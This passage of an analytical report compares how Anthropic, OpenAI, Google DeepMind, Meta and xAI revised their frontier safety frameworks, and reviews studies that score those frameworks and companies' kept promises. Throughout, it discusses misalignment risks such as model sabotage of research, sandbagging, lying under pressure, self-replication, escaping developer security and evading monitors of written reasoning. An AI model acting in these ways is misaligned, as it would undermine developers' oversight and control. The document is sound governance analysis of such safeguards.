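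On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. Anthropic added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The remaining threshold, previously the upper one, was the ability to compress into one year what would have been two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

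Later versions made the definition more precise and, in one respect, more demanding. Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double pace would have to bring an 81-fold one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI tools could speed up progress dramatically without crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant.

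The doubling criterion is a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration but a poor way to detect exposure to misalignment, which depends more on how much of the work AI systems do. A company could hand most of its research to AI systems, giving them many opportunities for sabotage, and still not meet the criterion because progress had become harder.

Anthropic still has to describe the risk from misalignment, but it no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Since version 3.0 of the policy, its risk reports have covered this risk whether or not a model has reached any threshold, including for internal models that carry out large-scale autonomous research.

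### From lowering safeguards to matching rivals

Version 3.0 also reversed the competitor clause. Under version 2.0, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it in certain circumstances.

Anthropic will delay a highly capable model, meaning one above the AI research threshold, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot match their safety. If a single rival introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

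The promises to delay are weaker than they look, because the first no longer applies if even one rival is close behind, and the second if even one is careless. In a race with several companies, whether Anthropic has to stop would therefore depend largely on the least careful of them. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions hold.

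### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the rewrite with an argument about collective action. Its steps, taken from the policy and from the announcement of version 3.0, are roughly these:

1. What matters for society is the total risk from all AI developers.
2. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
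3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. One company may be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone.
5. Governments are unlikely to require them of everyone soon.

A promise to pause until those safeguards are ready could therefore make the world less safe, and a company should promise only what it can achieve by itself.

The claim about total risk is correct, but hazards add up, so a company that pauses also removes its own contribution. Its pause makes the world more dangerous only if it leads rivals to add more hazard than the pause removed. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a near-total halt by slowing down too. Anthropic wrote in February 2026, and again in July, that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

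Outsiders cannot easily check the value of Anthropic's safety research, and any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could make the same argument.

The point about safeguards is the best supported, at least for security. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considers this currently impossible and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. But this point doesn't explain the change on misalignment. One developer can restrict what AI systems can reach inside the company, monitor them, and argue from evidence that they won't commit sabotage, all without a government.

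Anthropic's pessimism about governments rests partly on its experience with thresholds. It had expected a model crossing one to alert the world, but instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This ambiguity is a serious problem for every framework built on if-then commitments, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's solution.

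### Objections and a partial defence

Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but still object to how Anthropic treated it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied. He cites an old online exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He also cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

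Anthropic can reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, but this reply would be stronger if the company had corrected the impression that its commitments were more binding than they were. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says that staff could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. In May 2025, version 2.2 still called the policy a public commitment. Thomas considers the new version an improvement, but concedes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this was poor judgment.

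Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to use less responsible rivals as an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its standards only if someone else was reaching a threshold without protections, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to do so. Another critic in the same post, I.M.J. McInnis, denies that political will is simply a fact Anthropic must adapt to, because its own leaders have publicly dismissed the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it than it has.

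Chris Painter of METR fears that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A pause would have set one off. Williams and Freund likewise expect that a risk report admitting an unacceptable risk would draw much less reaction than a halt.

Still, they defend the rewrite on balance because they think the company's best option was to admit that it would not keep the promise. In their view, Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting this early was better than quietly breaking the promise later.

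The defence has limits. Even Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have bound itself to more measures within its power, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys very capable models. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so outsiders depend largely on its word. The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude, but that review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

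The old policy's record makes the loss more serious than this defence suggests. Anthropic says that having to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters against weapons misuse. That is some of the best evidence that a framework can change a developer's conduct, and it comes from the kind of binding requirement that version 3.0 gave up for more dangerous models. Anthropic hopes that public goals will have the same effect. The early completion of the jailbreak project is encouraging, but there is not yet a comparable case of a misalignment goal forcing the company to make a large sacrifice.

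### Slowing down without a rule

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but slowed down within a year. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors.

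These steps matter more than another revision of the text because they change Anthropic's conduct. They also suggest that Anthropic no longer regards all unilateral restraint as pointless. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a delay of a few weeks may not qualify. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much.

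The size of the steps also fits the collective-action argument, since Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all developers, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

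Version 3.4 did not require the delays and would not prevent Anthropic from ending them early. The company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

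## Framework revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often than Anthropic, but in a similar direction. Both companies now describe their procedures in more detail and pay more attention to misalignment. Both have also dropped fixed intervals for testing models, and Google's framework no longer mentions putting a model on hold until safeguards are ready.

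### OpenAI's rules for releasing a model

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards, and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower. A model with dangerous abilities could still reach the public if safeguards lowered its rating enough. OpenAI planned to check this by repeating the same tests with the safeguards in place.

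In an update for the Paris AI summit in February, OpenAI (2025) still described both rules as current. It replaced them two months later.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had only two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and a Critical model could open an unprecedented one. Severe harm meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework let OpenAI release a High model once its safeguards could "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified these, so it promised to halt development if a model reached that level. But it expected to update the framework before that happened, which made the promise hard to rely on.

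The bigger change was in how OpenAI decided whether a model was safe enough. Instead of repeating the capability tests, OpenAI would have its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judge whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI called the old method flawed, and had some reason to. Repeated tests can show that a protected model refuses to help with a weapon, but they reveal little about how long a determined user would need to get around the refusal, or how quickly staff would notice. But the new standard has no numerical threshold, so outsiders would find it harder to tell when OpenAI had broken it. In both versions of the framework, OpenAI's management appoints the group and can decide without it.

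OpenAI also weakened some of the checks on its own judgment. In 2023 it promised independent audits of its ratings and said it would hold emergency drills at least once a year. In 2025 it promised outside testing only if it thought a release warranted it and a suitable tester was available. It also gave the drills lower priority and chose instead to test its safeguards by attacking them continuously, which may well be more useful.

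### Which of OpenAI's thresholds moved

OpenAI did not simply raise every threshold in 2025.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, High | Helps people with basic training make a weapon, or helps an expert develop a new threat | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Somewhat looser |
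| Biological and chemical weapons, Critical | Includes helping anyone at all make a known weapon | No longer includes this | Looser |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software | Does so in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
| Autonomy, later AI self-improvement, Critical | Survives and copies itself profitably, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research by itself | Does research at a superhuman level, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Looser |

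Without the fixed 2021 baseline, each new model would look less dangerous because earlier models already offered similar help.

The last row matters most for misalignment. In 2023, a model that could copy its own weights past OpenAI's security counted as critical, so OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards reduced the risk. In 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication into its new "research categories", which have no thresholds. These also include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI said its threat models for replication were not mature enough for closer tracking.

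OpenAI's revised framework did add some duties. If a model reached the High level in any tracked category and could also act on its own for long periods, OpenAI had to write a report on safeguards against misalignment. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needed such safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, a requirement that later led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But for a model at the High level for self-improvement, the specific guidelines listed only security controls, which do little against sabotage by the model itself.

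### Persuasion and safeguards reports

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would have been rated critical. The category also included tests of deception and social engineering, so it was relevant to misaligned models as well as to propagandists. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited tracking to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify and chose to address it through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations.

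Google reached the opposite conclusion five months later and added manipulation to its framework. OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation again, in a separate governance framework it wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

The most useful addition in 2025 was the safeguards report. For each release of a model above a threshold, staff must list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each one to specific safeguards, present evidence that these work, and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by misaligned models. To argue that a misaligned model could not do severe harm, staff might show that it can't act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it lacks the necessary access.

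OpenAI also suggested demanding ways to test these arguments. For example, testers could train a model to be as hostile as they like and check whether the monitors detect what it does. This is a much better test than asking whether a model seems well behaved. However, OpenAI described the safeguards and tests as illustrations and did not commit to any of them for a particular release.

### The competitor clause

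If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in 2025, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Press accounts often shortened this to a right to relax whenever a rival does something risky. OpenAI actually set several conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it can then lower its own requirements only if:

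- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The last condition also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the rival's, so if the rival were careless enough, OpenAI would have to exceed only a very low standard.

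OpenAI's clause makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist needs only one capable model, so if an unprotected one is already available, a second may add little danger. But the hazards from misaligned models add up, so a second poorly monitored system at OpenAI would add another chance of disaster. The clause still applies to all of OpenAI's tracked categories, including self-improvement.

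Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group considers any release above a threshold, it weighs, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI does not have to announce when this factor changes the outcome.

### Google DeepMind from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind built its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) no longer contained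 the sentence.

Google still needs an approved safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. But it can keep developing the model without one if it considers the weights adequately secure.

Google's treatment of misalignment has changed in every version of its framework. In 2024, Google left misalignment to future work, though the framework had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Version 2.0 dropped that threshold and introduced two levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. A model would reach the lower level if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out serious loss of control without extra safeguards. Google would then use an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. At the upper level, this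 monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google did not yet have a solution.

Version 3.0 kept both levels but called them "illustrative only" and set no standard for acceptable risk. It did introduce safety cases for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that companies were likely to build such models into their own development work, where a misaligned model could cause harm before release.

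Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) put the lower level for misalignment into effect. Once a model reaches that level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards.

The new rule has two weaknesses. Google removed the upper level, which covered models whose dangerous reasoning a monitor can't catch. It also put the remaining level into a new class of "tracked capability levels", which are for significant but not severe harm, a strange place for models that might undermine human control. Google requires a safety case only at critical levels, and the critical levels in this area measure how much a model speeds up or automates AI research. A model that was very good at evading oversight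 but mediocre at research would therefore not need a safety case.

A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes a related criticism in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The staff member welcomes the earlier thresholds, but finds the definition of the misalignment level vague and notes that Google does not explain which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google also does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

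Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added manipulation as a risk, and version 3.1 keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google calls this threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for manipulation, weapons and cyberattack risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

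Google is more careful than OpenAI about one aspect of competition. When Google decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, but it does not list this as a factor for misalignment. For both misuse and misalignment, however, Google can accept less than the recommended level of security for model weights if its security matches that of other developers.

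Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, also uses version 3.1's critical and tracked levels. More than 25 pages of the report cover loss of control. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it.

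### Meta and xAI

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not misalignment. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone cause a catastrophe, and would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta couldn't reduce the risk. A model might not meet the "uniquely enable" condition if someone could cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, so the condition for stopping depends on competitors' models even without a separate clause about them.

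OpenAI acknowledged that it had drawn on Meta's framework for the criteria it later used to exclude persuasion. OpenAI also took the idea of capability and safeguards reports from Anthropic.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. The August version defined acceptable risk with numbers, which most frameworks avoid. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

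Outsiders can check numbers like these, but the limit on lying is far too weak, because a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. Even a much lower rate would not show what a model does when it has access to important systems and believes that nobody is watching.

### The changes compared

| Developer | Added | Removed | Loosened | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
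| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | Safeguards reports; safeguards against misaligned models | Persuasion; threshold for self-replication | Release standard; outside audits; competitor clause | Covers major new agents, and requires misalignment safeguards for some large-scale use |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 to April 2026 | Manipulation; misalignment level; stronger security | Promise of a hold; threshold for self-replication; upper misalignment level | Testing intervals; definition of accelerated AI research | Covers high-risk uses once a model reaches a research or misalignment level |
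| Meta, first version, 2025 | Rules for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | – | – | Restricts access to models at the critical level |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Numerical limits for release | – | – | Sets its numerical limits for deployment |

### Experience or pressure?

Developers usually attribute their revisions to experience. Early thresholds were guesses, and OpenAI described its own as speculative in 2023. Critics suspect that companies loosen rules because their models are about to reach the thresholds or because rivals are releasing similar models. If experience is the main cause, companies should be able to name what they learned, and they should tighten some rules as well as loosen others. If the critics are right, rules should weaken mostly when they are about to become burdensome.

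The changes to testing intervals fit the experience explanation best. OpenAI once planned new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Both dropped these fixed intervals. OpenAI explained in 2025 that new reasoning methods could make models more capable with less additional training, so computing power had become a poorer warning sign. Google now looks for material gains in ability, which is a reasonable response to the same problem.

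The change to OpenAI's release standard is harder to explain. The company gave a specific technical reason for abandoning the old ratings. It also wrote that its models had until then been too weak to pose severe risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. Later that year it applied its stronger protections against biological misuse to a new model, so it had replaced the rule shortly before the rule would have mattered. This could be a response to pressure, but a company that had found a flaw in its rule would also want to fix it before the rule was needed, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

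Neither explanation works well for self-replication and AI research. Mowshowitz had already argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the first version set its Critical thresholds, and its High threshold for autonomy, too high. If he was right, experience should have led OpenAI to lower them. But OpenAI stated in April 2025 that none of its models had reached a Critical level, and it said it had moved self-replication because it lacked mature threat models. That reason is plausible, but it is a poor argument for removing the threshold altogether when the danger is escape from human control.

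The competitor clause is explicitly a response to competition. OpenAI linked it to the possibility that a rival might release a dangerous system, and did not claim that one already had. By preparing for competitive pressure in advance, OpenAI could at least set conditions before it had a particular model to sell.

At Google, the pressure explanation is strongest for the promise of a hold, which the company weakened in February 2025 and removed in September. Flynn and colleagues did not mention the removal when they announced the new version. Google also removed the number from its threshold for accelerated AI research. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace, but version 3.0 referred only to substantial acceleration, which leaves Google more room to decide that its models have not reached the threshold. Google too applied stronger protections against biological misuse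 in 2025.

Google, by contrast, strengthened security and gave misalignment an operative threshold in 2026, while its models were becoming more capable. A company that responded only to pressure would have weakened its framework instead. But these additions probably burden Google less than halting development would, and new European and Californian rules had given it another reason to write more detailed procedures.

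Google has also shown restraint that it no longer promises in its framework. On 30 September 2026 it limited access to Gemini 4 Argon to a small group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, limits on customers' access protect less against misalignment than against misuse, because Google can still use the model internally.

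## Studies of what frameworks promise and whether companies kept their word

Comparing versions of a framework shows whether a company's promises grew stronger or weaker, but not how strong they were to begin with, so some researchers have scored the frameworks against a common standard. Others have looked for evidence that companies did what they promised. Whether they did bears more directly on hazard, but is much harder to establish from outside the company.

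### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible.

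The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if the company's commitment was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

| Criteria | Best company | Median | All best practices combined |
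|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% (right-hand column), three times the median, so much stronger promises appear feasible.

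That figure probably makes the industry look a little better than it is. It uses the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, including any that the researchers set too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score also belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such a company may promise more because it faces less pressure to deliver.

The gap in governance is still hard to excuse, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the companies' best practices combined score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for it.

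The scores were especially low for misalignment, with a median of 6% on measures against loss of control and a high of 30%, for OpenAI. Companies mostly described research they intended to do, partly because they can't promise safeguards that nobody knows how to build yet. Nine of the twelve companies also scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the others scored at most 10%. OpenAI had set up a workstream for this in its 2023 framework but left it out of the 2025 version.

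Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures whether a company has made a promise, not whether the promise is strict enough. Anthropic scored 100% for stating how often it tests its models, although it had lengthened the interval from three months to six the year before. Naver promised tests every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, and scored 90%. A company can therefore loosen a rule without losing points, as long as the rule remains specific.

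The scores also apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. And SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a United Arab Emirates company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and their published reasoning makes favouritism easier to detect, but a rater with no connection to G42 would have been better.

### Vague promises are hard to break

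Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they describe major decisions, including whether to pause development. As a result, outsiders often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

This affects how to read METR's comparison of the same twelve companies, last updated on 9 December 2025. METR identifies nine elements that the policies tend to share, such as the timing of tests, arrangements for accountability and plans for updates, and quotes the relevant passages, but it does not grade the policies. It finds that eight of the twelve companies state conditions for halting development, but if a company decides for itself whether the conditions hold, the clause may never force a halt. The policies also differ in purpose. Nvidia and Cohere, for example, emphasise risks in particular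 fields of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes, so the number of companies with frameworks overstates how many have made comparable promises about catastrophic risk.

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both made some promises vaguer. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases as it learned more about threats, but in version 3.0 it said it might do so if it considered this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who was responsible.

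Neither company published a log explaining these changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, and that without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it did this or weakened its commitments. Anthropic at least explained its reasons at length when it dropped its pause commitment.

Vague wording also distorts any count of broken promises. Anthropic had set itself an exact deadline for an evaluation, so in 2024 it could report that it had finished three days late. A company that promises to test "as appropriate" has no deadline to miss, so it looks more reliable than a company that makes precise promises. An industry could therefore reduce its number of broken promises by making weaker promises.

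Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently suit internal experimentation better than outside accountability. A company could learn a good deal with a flexible framework, but outsiders would have little way of knowing whether it had.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, from current harms to preparation for existential risk, and each company's overall grade is the average of the six.

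The table shows three of the four editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− |
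| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

The leading companies have better grades than in 2024, but their grades have stopped improving. Of the eight companies graded in both recent editions, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and only Meta got a higher one. Since models became much more capable over those months, a company with an unchanged grade may well have created more hazard.

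But the recent decline is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was only 0.02 below a C+. The institute also added a panellist and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so grades could fall for reasons unrelated to how companies manage their most dangerous models. For example, one reviewer criticised xAI because people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children, which is a serious failure but little evidence about loss of control.

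The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety, and six of the nine failed.

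None of the companies had run a trial of how much its current flagship model helped people cause harm. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. That order is a particular problem for misalignment because a misaligned model can do harm before its release.

Many of the grades depend on which indicators the institute chose. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and a reader who disagrees with the call could reasonably reject this as a measure of safety. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also admits it can't verify companies' claims and has too little information to assess how well they protect their models' weights.

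The index is also not independent of SaferAI's study. The institute's own panel graded the frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but this agreement counts for less than it would if the two investigations were separate. They disagreed about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed Meta's framework slightly higher because Meta described threats and monitoring in more detail, while the institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's.

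### The promises to the White House

The best systematic study of companies' conduct covers an older set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangers, protect their weights and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording where possible.

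A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

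The differences between promises were even larger:

- **Marking AI-generated audio and images:** 92%, though half of the companies made no such models and mostly earned their points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.
- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws:** 34%, with eight companies at zero.
- **Protecting model weights:** 17%, with eleven companies at zero and none with full marks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria for securing model weights. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

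Companies may have protected their weights despite the 17%. They may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and some of the sixteen hardly developed models of their own. But secrecy doesn't fully excuse the result, because the three highest scorers described some of their protections. Wang and colleagues argue that others could probably do the same without harming their security.

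The results on individual questions were similar. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk in the commitment, and only those two showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably when this also helped them sell products, although some of the more expensive measures are also easier to keep secret.

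The researchers sometimes scored generously, crediting constructive steps even when a company also acted against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. A company could therefore score highly despite mixed conduct.

More fundamentally, the study can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. To show that a promise had an effect, they would need to know what each company would have done without it. Partly for this reason, they recommend that companies report their progress within, say, six months of making a promise.

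The study also covers only the end of 2024, so it can't show a trend. Few of its questions concern misalignment. The commitment on testing covers AI's control of other systems, but a company could score well by marking its images and supporting education while knowing little about what its models would do unsupervised.

### Do better frameworks go with better conduct?

Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the White House study, so readers can compare what these companies wrote with the evidence of what they did.

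| Company | Framework score | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean identical order. This is mildly encouraging, because the rankings would probably have little in common if companies with detailed frameworks behaved no better than the others.

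But companies that publish a lot do better in both studies, and they could do so without being any safer than companies that publish little. The evidence also overlaps, since Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks among the documents that could earn a company points.

Large companies with established safety teams may both write better frameworks and take more precautions. A link between the two across companies, even if real, would therefore not show that a company becomes safer when it improves its framework. To infer falling hazard from maturing frameworks, one would have to show that change within companies over time.

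### Missed deadlines and missing reports

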